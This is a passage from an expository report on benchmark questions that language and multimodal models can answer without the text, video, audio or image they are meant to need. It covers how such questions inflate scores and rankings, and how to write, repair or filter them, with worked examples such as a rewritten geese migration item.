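They also gave the questions to 12 models with between 0 and 128 video frames. Six scored highest with no frames, and a seventh did as well without frames as with them. Gemma 3, the top model, got 84.8% without the video and 85.1% at best with it.

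For most of the stronger models, the frames made no measurable difference to the overall score. For five of the six models, the best score with frames was less than two points lower than without them, which is about the margin of error with 2,023 questions. Only InternVL3-8B did clearly worse with the video, by 4.5 points.

Two models did gain a lot from the frames. Keye-VL-8B rose from 62.5% to 75.0% and MiniCPM-V from 53.2% to 59.9%. These were the weakest models without the video, and Sheikholeslami and colleagues point out that they had less prior knowledge to rely on, so the video could contribute more. Their larger gains don't mean they understood the clips better.

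The labels are less reliable than they look because they come from one model. In a smaller test of 297 questions, Qwen3-VL-32B saw no frames but still correctly answered 55% of the questions labelled as needing ordered frames. GPT-4o had to answer a question correctly five times in a row for it to get that label, yet it later got only 61.8% of such questions right with the video. The frames were sampled differently in the two GPT-4o tests, which may explain some of the difference. The true share of questions that need frames in order could well be below 34.8%.

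Stricter question writing seems to reduce inflation. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rejected questions that could be answered without seeing one brief, critical event. The best of 34 models scored 39.6%, although strict marking partly explains the low score.

### Safety questions

A question about safety can be easy to answer without its passage because the right answer is often standard advice. On DementiaCare-Bench, Qwen3-VL-32B got every clinical safety question right without seeing any of the video. These questions ask what a carer should do in principle, such as encourage someone to take medicine without force or argument. On two-option questions about whether the carer in the clip had responded appropriately, the model scored 50%, the same as guessing. A company that wanted to use such a model to monitor or advise carers would learn much more from the second result.

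The audit of video benchmarks includes some about physical safety:

| Benchmark | Subject | Chance | No video | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSafetyBench | Industrial workplaces | 6.2% | 14.7% | 42.1% |
| VRU-Accident | Road accidents | 25% | 48.3% | 76.0% |

After a correction for guessing, a model can answer about 9% of the industrial questions and 31% of the road questions without the video. Most questions in both benchmarks require the video, so a safety test need not have this flaw.

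### Sound

In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks of speech, music and other sounds. One question asks for the source of a "moo sound", so it can be answered without hearing the recording. The researchers left the audio out completely because earlier work had found that even a silent recording can affect a model's answers.

The models kept between 60% and 72% of their full scores without the sound. Subtracting chance from both scores brings these ratios down considerably:

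| Benchmark | With sound | Without | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 72% | 42% |

MMAU-Pro has the highest ratio, partly because the models did badly on it even with the sound. MMAU has the largest share of questions that the models could answer without the sound, about 26% after correcting for guessing, compared with 12% for MMAR and 14% for MMAU-Pro.

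Some questions within a benchmark also depended on sound more than others. Without the recording, the models lost 25 to 28 points on questions about speech, but only three on MMAU-Pro's questions about other sounds. On its open-ended questions, they did slightly better without the recording (67.9%) than with it (66.0%), possibly because an AI judge marks vague but sensible answers generously.

Foo and colleagues also report that only 3.0% to 4.2% of the questions that need sound require the whole recording. This figure is probably far too low. They cut the recordings into two to five pieces and counted a question as answerable from a fragment if any piece led to a right answer, which gave several chances for a lucky guess. Their other measure avoids this problem by averaging over the pieces. On that measure, accuracy fell gradually as the pieces got shorter, though less than one might expect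 if the questions required careful listening throughout.

### Figures in papers

Asadi and colleagues found that image benchmarks often have the same flaw. Figures from research papers add a complication, because a system that doesn't have the figure may still have the text around it.

Jonah and colleagues had a language model write 35 questions about figures in computer science papers, each meant to be answerable only from the figure. A program then searched for the answers in the text available to the search system. It found five in the captions and four elsewhere in the papers, leaving 26 questions that needed the figure. A system that had read only the text could therefore have been credited with reading the figure on about a quarter of the questions.

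With 35 questions, the margin of error is about 15 points. The researchers also used captions that GPT-4o had written from the images, rather than the papers' own, so it isn't surprising that some contained the answers. Because the researchers wrote new questions, their result doesn't show how many questions in published figure benchmarks have this flaw.

The same check found no leaks in 35 questions about PubLayNet figures. Every model scored zero without the images and got only two to four questions right with them. The systems often failed to find the right figure or couldn't read it.

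### Do the rankings change?

These studies show that absolute scores are too high. The ranking of models changes only if some models gain more than others from questions that don't need the passage, and by enough to close the gap between their scores.

The ranking on DementiaCare-Bench changes little when scores count only the questions labelled as needing ordered frames. Of the 66 possible pairs of the 12 models, 57 stay in the same order, eight reverse and one is tied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtakes Gemma 3 for first place, and Qwen3-VL-30B falls from sixth to ninth. Most of the reversals involve differences of less than four points, so chance could explain some of them. Similarly, Balepur and Rudinger found that rankings hardly changed on questions where shortcuts in the options no longer helped.

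Results on the sound benchmarks suggest that larger changes are possible. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 came third of the eight models with 75.0%, and DeSTA-2.5 came fifth with 65.2%. Without the sound, Audio Flamingo 3 got 60.9% and DeSTA-2.5 got 28.1%. After a correction for guessing, Audio Flamingo 3 correctly answered about 52% of the questions for which it needed the sound, and DeSTA-2.5 about 64%, which would reverse their order.

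The two percentages can't be compared fairly, though, because they cover different questions. Audio Flamingo 3 could answer almost half of the test without the recordings, and the remaining questions may have been harder. DeSTA-2.5 may also have guessed less often when it had no recording. A fair comparison would score both models on the same questions, after removing those that either model could answer without the recording.

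Yang and colleagues report bigger changes in ranking when models are judged by how much their scores fall as documents get longer, relative to their scores on short ones. Of four models, Qwen2.5-14B came first by average score on long documents and last by this measure, while Llama 3.1 8B went from third to first. A ranking on long documents therefore partly reflects how well models handle short ones. This doesn't show that prior knowledge changes the ranking, because the models had the passages throughout, and Yang and colleagues had already filtered out questions that could be answered without them.

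There is good evidence for small changes in ranking, but the case for large ones still rests mostly on argument. Removing weak questions and rescoring the models would test this more directly.

### False progress

Scores can also rise from one generation of models to the next because the newer models know more or guess better, even if they read, watch or listen no better than before. Foo and colleagues' results make it possible to check this for two of the Qwen models, an early one and a later, larger one. The last column estimates how often each model was right on questions that it couldn't answer without the sound:

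| Benchmark | Model | With sound | Without | Right when it needed the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | Qwen2-Audio | 63.9% | 38.3% | 56% |
| MMAU | Qwen3-Omni | 77.4% | 56.6% | 61% |
| MMAR | Qwen2-Audio | 46.3% | 26.0% | 46% |
| MMAR | Qwen3-Omni | 69.7% | 44.1% | 59% |
| MMAU-Pro | Qwen2-Audio | 44.8% | 31.4% | 40% |
| MMAU-Pro | Qwen3-Omni | 59.5% | 43.2% | 47% |

On MMAU, the published score rose by 13.5 points, but the score without any sound rose by 18.3. Accuracy on questions that needed the sound rose by only about five points. On MMAR, accuracy on such questions rose by 14 points, compared with 23 for the published score, and on MMAU-Pro it rose by seven, compared with 15. The newer model does seem to use the sound better, but roughly half of the apparent improvement comes from questions it can now answer without it.

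The real improvement may be somewhat larger than this. The newer model could answer more questions without the sound, and those were probably the easier ones, so its score in the last column is for a harder set of questions. The scores also can't show whether the newer model had learned more facts or become better at spotting cues in the options.

Training on questions like those in the test can have the same effect, as Brown and colleagues showed with VSI-Bench's templates. Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-32B on 1,940 examples made from their own benchmark's questions, half of them with frames from the wrong clip so that the model would learn to decline when the video didn't match. On 297 questions about other videos, its score with 32 frames rose from 80.4% to 93.1%. It also rose by 12.4 points on the questions GPT-4o could answer without the video. The researchers say this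 can't reflect better use of the video, and that the model had most likely adapted to the benchmark's vocabulary and phrasing. On questions labelled as needing frames in order, the model gained 13.5 points with 32 frames and 7.4 points with no frames.

The case for false progress on long-document benchmarks still rests more on argument than on measurement. Newer models know more facts, as their scores on SimpleQA Verified show, and many of these benchmarks use published texts, so this knowledge has very likely raised their scores. Measuring the effect would require giving several generations of models the same questions without the documents, as Foo and colleagues did with questions about audio.

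## Writing questions that need the passage

A question writer has to decide which passage to use, what to ask about it, what the wrong options should say, and whether to offer options at all. It makes sense to decide in that order, because even excellent wrong options can't make a question depend on the passage if everybody already knows the answer.

### What the official guidance asks for

In *PIRLS 2016 Item Writing Guidelines*, Mullis and Martin tell writers for PIRLS, the international study of children's reading, to develop items that "can be answered only by having read the text". Reviewers then go through a checklist for each item and first check whether students need to read the passage.

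The rule is hard to follow. The guidelines include a sample story in which a farmer finds an eagle chick and raises it among his hens. One question asks what the farmer did with the chick when he brought it home. Few people would guess the answer, that he trained it to be a chicken, when the other options include setting it free and making it a new nest. But the next question opens with the statement that the chick behaved like a chicken, which gives anyone who reads on a strong clue. Mullis and Martin specifically tell writers to avoid such clues.

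The next question asks for two examples of the chick's behaviour. The scoring guide accepts walking like a chicken and pecking the ground for food, so a child who has seen a chicken could get full marks without reading the story.

Writers can ask questions that need background knowledge. OECD's *PISA 2018 Reading Framework*, written for an international test of students near the end of compulsory schooling, treats all comprehension as partly combining the text with what the reader already knows. PISA varies the texts and tasks but can't control the knowledge each student brings to them. A writer therefore has to consider the best-informed test takers as well as the average ones.

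### Choosing the passage

To keep a model from knowing the answers in advance, a writer can use a passage that is new, private, obscure or invented. New documents help only until developers train the next model. Private ones, such as a company's leases, are realistic, but publishing the test makes them public. Obscure ones help only if the writer has guessed correctly that they aren't in the training data. Invented ones are unknown to the model until someone publishes them, but they take work to write and may not resemble anything people read.

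School tests can use new writing too. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Reading Assessment and Item Specifications* for the 2026 US national assessment set parameters for commissioned texts. Ready and colleagues wanted newly written fiction for the same reason a benchmark maker might.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined several of these approaches in CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks based on 500 passages. Experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country. They also altered real material, such as historical events or scientific definitions, and used specialised or very recent documents. Each passage and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare, for a total of roughly 10,000 hours.

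GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of 1,000 randomly sampled tasks without the passages. With them, it solved 23.7% of the full set, the best result among ten models. The no-passage score is low partly because an answer must meet every criterion for its task, about 17 on average, so a model that could meet half of them from memory would still score zero on the task. The model may still have answered some parts from memory. For example, one criterion requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, which a model may well know.

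If a passage alters real material, a model may also notice that a changed fact is false and refuse to accept it, as Lai and Huang's models often did when the instructions allowed it. Invented material mostly avoids this problem because it has no real facts to contradict.

A program can generate fictional passages much more cheaply than experts can write them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, built LongBioBench from biographies of invented people. For each person, a program picks six attributes, such as a hobby, from prepared lists and fits them into human-written template sentences. It places one biography among many others and asks, for example, what that person's hobby is. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, failed when given only the questions. Larger models should fail too, because nobody can know an invented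 person's hobby without the biography, and the program can generate new people for every test.

A long list of similar biographies is not much like a contract or a novel, though. Yang and colleagues compared models' scores on LongBioBench with their scores on HELMET, a benchmark of more realistic long-document tasks. The correlation was 0.853, compared with 0.559 for RULER, an older artificial benchmark that hides facts in unrelated text. This is encouraging, but with only 12 models, the true figure for LongBioBench could plausibly be from about 0.55 to 0.96. A correlation also shows only that the same models tend to do well on both tests. Looking up a hobby doesn't require following an argument, and Yang and colleagues accept that their benchmark can't fully replace real tasks.

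For a company that wants to test its model on customers' contracts, a reasonable compromise is to start with a real contract and have a lawyer change the names, dates, sums and some of the terms. The edited contract keeps the structure and routine parts of a real one, but a model that answers from memory of the original will get questions about the changed terms wrong.

### Writing the question

The best questions ask about something in the passage that could easily have been different. The farmer could have done many things with an eagle chick, but birds that fly south in winter nearly always do so for the same reason.

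In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, Säuberli and Clematide looked at what makes questions guessable. Six native German speakers, all students or recent graduates, marked answer options as right or wrong for questions about ten simplified news articles, first without the article and then with it. People wrote some of the questions, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote the others.

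The questions that most annotators guessed correctly were mainly about well-known events or ideas. The hard-to-guess questions tended to be about the article itself, such as what it says about a subject. Several options might be true, but only some of them were in the article. The human writers included at least one question like this for most articles, while the two models wrote fewer of them.

Annotators were more accurate with the article than without it, by 29 points on the human-written questions, 26 on GPT-4's and 19 on Llama 2's. With so few articles, the difference between the human writers and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

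It helps to write questions whose answers in the text could differ from a sensible guess. Adding "according to the text" to a question isn't enough, because if the text agrees with common knowledge, a model can still guess the answer without reading it.

One of the hard-to-guess questions was "What is the text about?", which seems to contradict the older finding that people can often answer main-idea questions without the passage. The options probably explain the difference. A broad answer doesn't stand out if all four options are equally broad themes that a news article might have.

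Asking only for names and dates would be another mistake. Such questions usually need the passage, but they test little more than the ability to search it. PIRLS gives only 20% of its marks to finding information the text states outright, and the rest to inference, interpretation and evaluation. An inference can depend on the passage just as much as a name does, if it starts from facts the reader couldn't have expected.

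When the passage is a large collection, the question must also identify the document it is about. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MultiHaystack*, wrote questions about more than 46,000 documents, images and videos, and discarded any without an anchor such as an object, a place or a time. An anchor can reveal the answer, so they also discarded questions that could be answered without their source, which left 747.

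Giving an item to someone who hasn't read the passage is a safer test than asking a colleague's opinion of it. Säuberli and Clematide asked their annotators to rate each item from 1 to 5, considering whether it could be answered only after reading the text. The ratings had no clear relationship to how guessable the items were. GPT-4's items got the most perfect ratings, 84 out of 180, although many were easy to guess. Säuberli and Clematide suggest that the annotators cared more about whether an item had a clear answer. The annotators also had the article in front of them, which makes it hard to imagine not knowing what it says.

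### Writing the distractors

A distractor has two jobs. It has to look plausible to someone who hasn't read the passage, and it has to be clearly wrong to someone who has. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, give writers a procedure for this:

1. Mark the critical span, the part of the passage that contains the information needed for the answer.
2. Write the correct answer, in different words from the critical span where possible.
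3. Write a distractor that a reader might choose after misunderstanding the critical span.
4. Write a distractor based on another part of the passage, and mark that part too. It can be a true statement, as long as it doesn't answer the question.
5. Write a distractor that sounds plausible but has no support in the passage.

One of their items asks about the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs, which comes up in an article about Bolivians' right to chew coca leaves. The correct answer is that the convention regulates international drug policy. A reader who misunderstands the critical span might choose the second option, that it was for discussing whether Bolivians could chew the leaves. The third option is about Bolivia's constitution, which the article mentions elsewhere, and the fourth is about extraditing drug traffickers, which the article never mentions.

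This item doesn't show the method's benefit very well, because most people would expect a drugs convention to regulate drug policy, and that option is also the broadest. On average, though, the method seems to help. Berzak and colleagues used it to write OneStopQA, a set of 486 questions about paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles, and compared it with RACE, a set of English exam questions used in many earlier studies. The questions in both sets have four options.

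| Who answered, and with what | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the passage | 39.3% | 31.9% |
| RoBERTa, without the passage | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa, options only | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| RoBERTa, passage and options but no question | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| RoBERTa, everything | 82.9% | 86.0% |

Comparing RoBERTa's no-passage scores on RACE and OneStopQA is a little unfair to RACE. The model trained on nearly 88,000 RACE questions and only a few hundred from OneStopQA, so it had a better chance to learn the habits of RACE's writers. But people had no such training, and they also guessed less well on OneStopQA. The *Guardian* articles are public, so current models may do better than RoBERTa did without being shown them.

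People chose different distractors depending on whether they had the passage. Without it, they chose the unsupported distractor 27.5% of the time, more often than either of the other distractors. With it, they chose the unsupported distractor only 2.2% of the time, but the misunderstanding distractor 10.3% of the time. A writer who used only unsupported distractors would therefore catch people who guess but miss people who read carelessly.

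Marking the critical span also lets the writer check that the question depends on it. When Berzak and colleagues deleted only those spans, RoBERTa's score fell from 86.0% to 41.1%, almost as low as its score without the passage.

One weakness of this method is that a model can ignore the question and look for the option that agrees with the passage, because the passage always supports the correct answer. When RoBERTa was given the passage and options without the question, it scored higher on OneStopQA than on RACE. Writers can make this shortcut harder by using more distractors that are true according to the passage but answer a different question.

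Plausible distractors can also be correct. Three people unanimously judged 18.3% of a sample of RACE questions to have no single correct answer, compared with 3.4% for OneStopQA. The writer of a reading test should be able to point to the words in the passage that make each distractor wrong, or confirm that nothing in the passage supports it.

#### Keeping the wording even

The wording of the options can give away the answer even when their content doesn't. Mullis and Martin tell PIRLS writers to:

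- keep the options similar in length, complexity and grammar, and avoid putting extra detail in the correct one;
- avoid repeating a word from the question in only one of the options;
- leave out "all of these" and "none of these";
- avoid pairs that cover every possibility, such as day and night, because one of them must be right.

Berzak and colleagues add that the options should all have similar wording or all have different wording, because if three are alike, the fourth stands out. If a writer can't avoid that, the odd one should be the correct answer no more often than any other type.

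Adding more distractors can make questions easier to answer from the options alone, even though going from four options to ten lowers the chance level from 25% to 10%. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer using only the options. It got 39% on unseen exam questions from MMLU, which have four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, with the additional wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for guessing, the share of questions it could answer from the options rose from 19% to 34%.

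The likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo's wrong options don't read quite like the original right ones. Having a language model write the questions as well as all the options didn't solve the problem either. Qwen3-4B scored 61% from the options alone on a version of MMLU that a model had generated entirely from documents.

### Choosing the format

If the options are the problem, the writer can leave them out. Chandak and colleagues make a strong case for this. On MMMU-Pro, which also has ten options for each question, their trained model got 51% right with neither the image nor the question. (This may be somewhat too high. They pooled two versions of the benchmark, and if a question appeared in both, the model could have trained on one copy and met the other in the test.)

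Their alternative is for the model to write its own answer. A second model then gets the question, that answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same. To find out how well this works, they compared several ways of marking mathematics answers with a program that could check the answers reliably. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

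| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| A large model judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| A very small model compares the answer with a reference | 0.97 |
| A large model compares the answer with a reference | 0.98 |

Most errors in the multiple-choice version came from models that chose the right option but couldn't produce the answer without the options. On two sets of harder questions in other subjects, human graders agreed with the models that did the matching about as well as they agreed with each other. Chandak and colleagues also found that matching cost no more than multiple choice and changed the ranking of several models.

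The question has to be specific enough to have one answer, or a short list of acceptable ones. "Which of these is true of geese?" makes no sense without options. Many questions from existing tests need rewriting first, and a few aren't worth converting.

Free-form questions remove the cues that answer options give, but test-takers can still use prior knowledge, as the question about the eagle chick's behaviour shows. Asking for evidence as well partly solves this. Another PIRLS question about the same story asks what the farmer's friend was like and what he did that shows it. A child might guess that he was kind to animals and earn one point, but the second point requires an example from the story.

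### Repairing the migration question

The question about why birds fly south needs several changes to close all five routes to a right answer.

The first change is to the passage, so that the birds leave for a reason nobody could know in advance:

> Most of the geese at Marram Point stay all winter. Snow sometimes covers the stubble where they feed, but the warden, Ines Dahl, puts out grain. The geese that roost on the gravel bank can't stay. The November tides cover it, and every year those birds leave for Sorrel Island, twelve miles south.

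The question becomes "Why do some geese leave Marram Point in November?" General knowledge no longer supplies the answer, but it can still rule out the wrong ones if the writer keeps the old distractors:

- A. To lay their eggs
- B. To escape the tide
- C. To sleep until spring
- D. To teach their young to fly

Geese lay their eggs in spring and don't hibernate, and by November their young can already fly. Only the tide is left, so most adults would still get this right without the passage. New options close that route:

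- A. The tide covers where they feed
- B. The tide covers where they sleep
- C. Snow covers where they feed
- D. Snow covers where they sleep

The answer is B. A reader who thinks "it" refers to the stubble will choose A. C is sometimes true at Marram Point but isn't why the geese leave, and nothing in the passage supports D. No option stands out, because each half of the wording appears twice. A guesser would probably pick C, which is closest to what people know about migration.

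The writer then has to check the other questions on the passage for clues. "How far do the geese fly when the tide covers the gravel bank?" would give away the tide and, since little grows on gravel, probably the rest of the answer to another question. "How far is Sorrel Island from Marram Point?" asks for the same fact without those clues.

A model could still have memorised the item, so the writer can make four versions of the passage, each with a different correct option, and keep some of them unpublished. A model that has memorised B as the answer will be right on only one of the four. The same versions reduce the effect of luck, because an evaluator can give credit only to a model that gets all four right in separate calls. A blind guesser would do that once in 256 attempts on average.

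Dropping the options would also make a lucky guess unlikely. The marking guide should then require both the tide and the place where the geese sleep, because flooding alone is a fair guess about birds that live on a marsh.

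## Removing or repairing faulty questions

Benchmark makers often learn which questions are weak only after they have published the benchmark and others have reported scores on it. They can delete the questions that models answer correctly without the passage, write better distractors, or give each question a second passage that changes the answer.

### Adding a second passage

Researchers used the second-passage method to repair VQA, a large set of questions about photographs released in 2015. Its makers had reported how well a model did when given only the questions, and language bias soon became a common worry. Brown and colleagues recount that in 2017 researchers released a second version, which paired questions with complementary images that led to different answers. For a question about the colour of a bus, one photograph might show a red bus and the other a green one. A model that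 ignores the photographs gives the same answer for both, so it can be right about only one of them.

In 2018 another group kept the original questions but divided them differently between training and testing, so that the usual answers differed between the two. This takes less work because it needs no new images. But it only detects models that learned the usual answers from the training part, and most current models learned them elsewhere.

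With a written passage, a second version is easy to make:

1. Find the words in the passage that settle the answer.
2. Change them so that a different option becomes right, and leave the question and options alone.
3. Have someone check that the old answer is now wrong and that the rest of the passage still makes sense.
4. Ask about each version in a separate call, and give credit only if both answers are right.

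For the warden item, the second version has an intact footbridge and fog over the marsh. Someone who guesses at random gets both versions right one time in 16, and someone who always picks the fog never does. The question doesn't have to be made harder to guess, because repeating the same guess no longer gets credit. A small edit also keeps cues such as a law firm's letterhead the same in both versions, whereas a second photograph might change them.

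The method doubles the cost of running the test, and finding or making a second video is much harder than editing a paragraph. The method also works badly when the new version contradicts something strongly reinforced in the model's training.

### Replacing the distractors

Adversarial filtering is an automatic way to choose distractors that a classifier can't easily recognise. Researchers introduced it for SWAG, in which a model picks the likeliest of four endings to a scene. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, explain how it works:

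1. A language model writes far more wrong endings than the test needs.
2. The researchers divide the items at random into a training part and a test part.
3. They train classifiers on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the test part, they swap the wrong endings that the classifiers recognise easily for others from the pool.
5. They repeat this with new random divisions until the classifiers' accuracy settles.
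6. People remove any "wrong" ending that seems realistic.

*SWAG* (2018) started with 1,023 wrong endings per item, filtered them down to nine, and then had crowd workers check five of those.

When SWAG came out, the best models got less than 60% of the items right, but BERT soon came close to the human score, largely by recognising the style of the endings. BERT still got 60.4% with no context and the words of every ending shuffled. To test whether a better filter would have helped, Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering procedure with BERT as the classifier. With wrong endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%. With endings from GPT, a newer language model, it fell below 30%. The original pool didn't contain enough convincing endings for a filter to select.

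HellaSwag used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to filter them. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to write something absurd, which made them easier for people to reject, but also for BERT. The researchers settled on two-sentence endings for the items based on how-to articles. Many of the shorter endings to video captions were too realistic, and people at first got only 60% of those items right. Workers rated the endings, and the researchers replaced the realistic ones until people reached 94%.

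On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Models not used in the filtering also scored poorly, including one that dropped from 59% on SWAG to 33.3%. But the improvement didn't last. Five years later, Llama 2 scored higher with only the endings than BERT had with the context.

#### Rewriting in response to a model's reasoning

A language model can also explain how it solved an item, so the writer can see what to change. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA*, used such explanations when turning biologists' long questions about microscope images into multiple-choice items. In their first attempt, a language model converted each question in one step, and GPT-4o answered 93% of the resulting items correctly without the images. The correct options were about twice as long as the distractors, and knowledge of general biology was enough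 to rule out many of the distractors.

They first brought the items into line with the rules for writing medical exams, which made the options more equal in length. They then ran a loop:

1. A model answers the item without the image.
2. If it is right, it explains how it worked out the answer.
3. A second model rewrites the question and distractors so that those strategies no longer work.
4. A checker confirms that the question and its correct answer still mean the same.
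5. The loop starts again, and ends when the first model gets the item wrong.

One question was what had caused "eye-ball" shaped features in an image of a neuron. The answer was ice contamination, which the model inferred from which option usually produces round shapes. The rewritten question calls the features spherical, and the new distractors include air bubbles and clumps of protein, which could look very similar.

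Scores with the images fell steeply after the rewriting. OpenAI's o1, which took no part in it, went from 81.6% to 52.8%. GPT-4o, which did take part, went from 79.7% to 46.8%. Burgess and colleagues report a small bias against the models used in the rewriting. The evidence for this is clearer for GPT-4o, which lost 41% of its score, than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lost 37%, because three models not used in the rewriting lost between 35% and 38%.

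The biologist who wrote each question checked the final version, since a rewrite can introduce new faults, such as a second correct answer. If a question never passed the loop, the researchers kept the version from before the loop.

Sometimes the wording of a question reveals too much, and replacing the distractors won't fix it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions for *MEMLENS* about long conversations that include pictures, and replaced names in the text with references to the pictures. "Golden Gate Bridge" became "the bridge shown in" the image, so a model has to recognise the bridge before it can use what it knows about it. After this step, automatic screening and three rounds of human review, 789 of about 20,000 candidates remained. On the 634 whose evidence included pictures, GPT-5.4 scored 93.1% with the pictures and 1.7% without them. They made this change while writing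 new questions, but the same edit works on existing ones.

### Deleting questions

Deleting faulty questions is the simplest remedy, but the result depends heavily on the rule used to identify them. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) removed college-level questions that text-only models could answer without the images. *KAIROS* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did the same for questions about videos of 10 to 30 minutes. Asadi and colleagues proposed B-Clean, a method for filtering any existing benchmark. The last column of the table below shows how many flawless four-option questions each rule would delete if the models guessed at random and independently.

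| Filter | It deletes an item if | Flawless items deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | At least three of four models are right more than five times in ten | About 0.003% |
| Kairos | At least three of five models are right in a single try | 10% |
| B-Clean | Any of three models is right in a single try | 58% |

For Kairos, the chance that exactly three of five guessers are right is 8.8%, with another 1.5% for four and 0.1% for all five. B-Clean keeps an item only if all three guessers are wrong, and the chance of that is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%.

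#### Kairos

Ming and colleagues had taken some care over the wrong options. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions from detailed text descriptions of the videos and based the wrong options on descriptions of other moments in the same video. Even so, the filter deleted 19,430 of 25,707 items, or 76%. If every item had been sound, lucky guesses would have led to only about 2,700 deletions, so most of the items were answerable from the text. At least two people then reviewed each of the 6,277 remaining items while watching the video, and 2,870 passed.

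The filter left some weak items in place. On a sample of 500, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.6% without the videos, so it could answer about 13% of the items after a correction for guessing. This model was one of the five used in the filter, but the filter kept items that only one or two of the five could answer.

The same model scored 9.6 points above chance on Kairos and between 12 and 36 points above chance on nine other video benchmarks. LVBench was the closest, at 12.4, and with 500 items each, a difference of three points could easily be luck. Kairos is clearly better than most of the nine, but perhaps not all of them.

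#### B-Clean

B-Clean is meant for comparing a particular group of models:

1. Each model answers the whole benchmark without the images.
2. The evaluator deletes every item that any of them got right.
3. As an option, the evaluator trains a text-only model on the deleted items and any training data, and deletes whatever else it can answer.
4. All the models answer the remaining items with the images.

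Asadi and colleagues applied this method, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models. About a quarter of the questions in each benchmark remained. The table gives the models' scores with the images, before and after the other questions were removed.

| Benchmark | Items left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
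| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Three quarters of MMMU-Pro's items were deleted, but some of these were sound items that a model had guessed correctly. If the guesses were independent, at least one model could answer about 41% of the items without guessing, and lucky guesses led to the deletion of another 34%, or nearly 600 sound items. The true number of sound items lost is probably smaller, because models often make the same guesses. Asadi and colleagues say that the high deletion rates don't necessarily reflect poor quality.

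Repeated runs would prevent most removals caused by lucky guesses. If a question were removed only when some model answered it correctly in all three of its runs, a flawless test would lose about 5% of its questions to three random guessers, instead of 58%.

#### Comparing with random deletion

Any deletion changes the scores a little, so an evaluator needs to compare a filter with deleting the same number of items at random. AFLite, an earlier method that repeatedly deletes the items that classifiers predict most easily, included this check, and Brown and colleagues adopted the same check.

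Researchers wrote rules for each question type in VSI-Bench, the template-based video benchmark, and used them to delete 54% of its items. Before the deletion, a video model trained on similar questions scored 57.1% with the videos and 44.7% without them. Afterward, it scored 48.7% and 32.0%, so the gap grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Random deletion left the gap at 12.4 points. An automatic filter that deleted the same number of items produced a gap of 14.1 to 14.7 points, which is better than random deletion but not as good as the hand-written rules.

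A filter designed to find learnable patterns did nothing useful on MMMU, where the main problem was prior knowledge and the trained model had learned almost nothing from the test's patterns. Deleting the 100 most suspect items raised another model's gap from 6.7 points to 7.5, but random deletions produced gaps from 4.6 to 8.8.

### What the surviving questions have in common

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, which is below chance. The number of options varies between items, and Burgess and colleagues put the chance level at 22.0%. At that rate, guessing would get about 53 of the 240 remaining items right, while GPT-5.1 got 37. Guessing would produce a score that low about one time in 100. The 22.0% figure is a little high for the filtered set, because items with more options are more likely to survive the filter. If all 240 items have five options, chance is 20%, and guessing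 would get 37 or fewer right about one time in 20.

The likely explanation is a selection effect. B-Clean keeps the items that the models guessed wrong, including many where the models' biases favor a wrong option. Those biases mislead the models again when they are retested on the same items.

Suppose a model gets no information from the images on a test of 100 four-option items. On each item, it picks one option 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The option it picks most often is correct on 25 items, so the model averages 25% on the whole test. A filter that deletes every item the model answers correctly in one run will leave about 75 items, and the model's most frequent pick is wrong on about 68 of them. If the model is run again on those 75 items, it will average 16%.

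So the filtered score doesn't show that GPT-5.1 can't use microscope images. It got about 604 of the 802 deleted items right with the images, compared with 456 without them. It therefore got at least 148 of the deleted items right only with the image. Some of these were probably lucky second guesses, but the filter must also have removed items on which the image helped.

Questions where the passage contradicts expectations test reading well, but they are harder than most, so a score on a set full of them is a poor measure of how well a model reads ordinary documents.

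The filter also tends to keep items with a wrong answer key, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. If 30 of 1,000 items have the wrong key and all 30 are among the 250 that survive, their share rises from 3% to 12%. Someone should therefore check the surviving items by hand. The reviewers of Kairos rejected more than half of the items that survived its filter, for a range of faults.

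B-Clean's scores also can't be compared with those of a model that wasn't used in the filtering. The filter removes every question that any of the original three models guessed correctly, but it keeps those that only the new model would guess correctly. Asadi and colleagues therefore say that the scores are only good for comparing the models included in the filtering.

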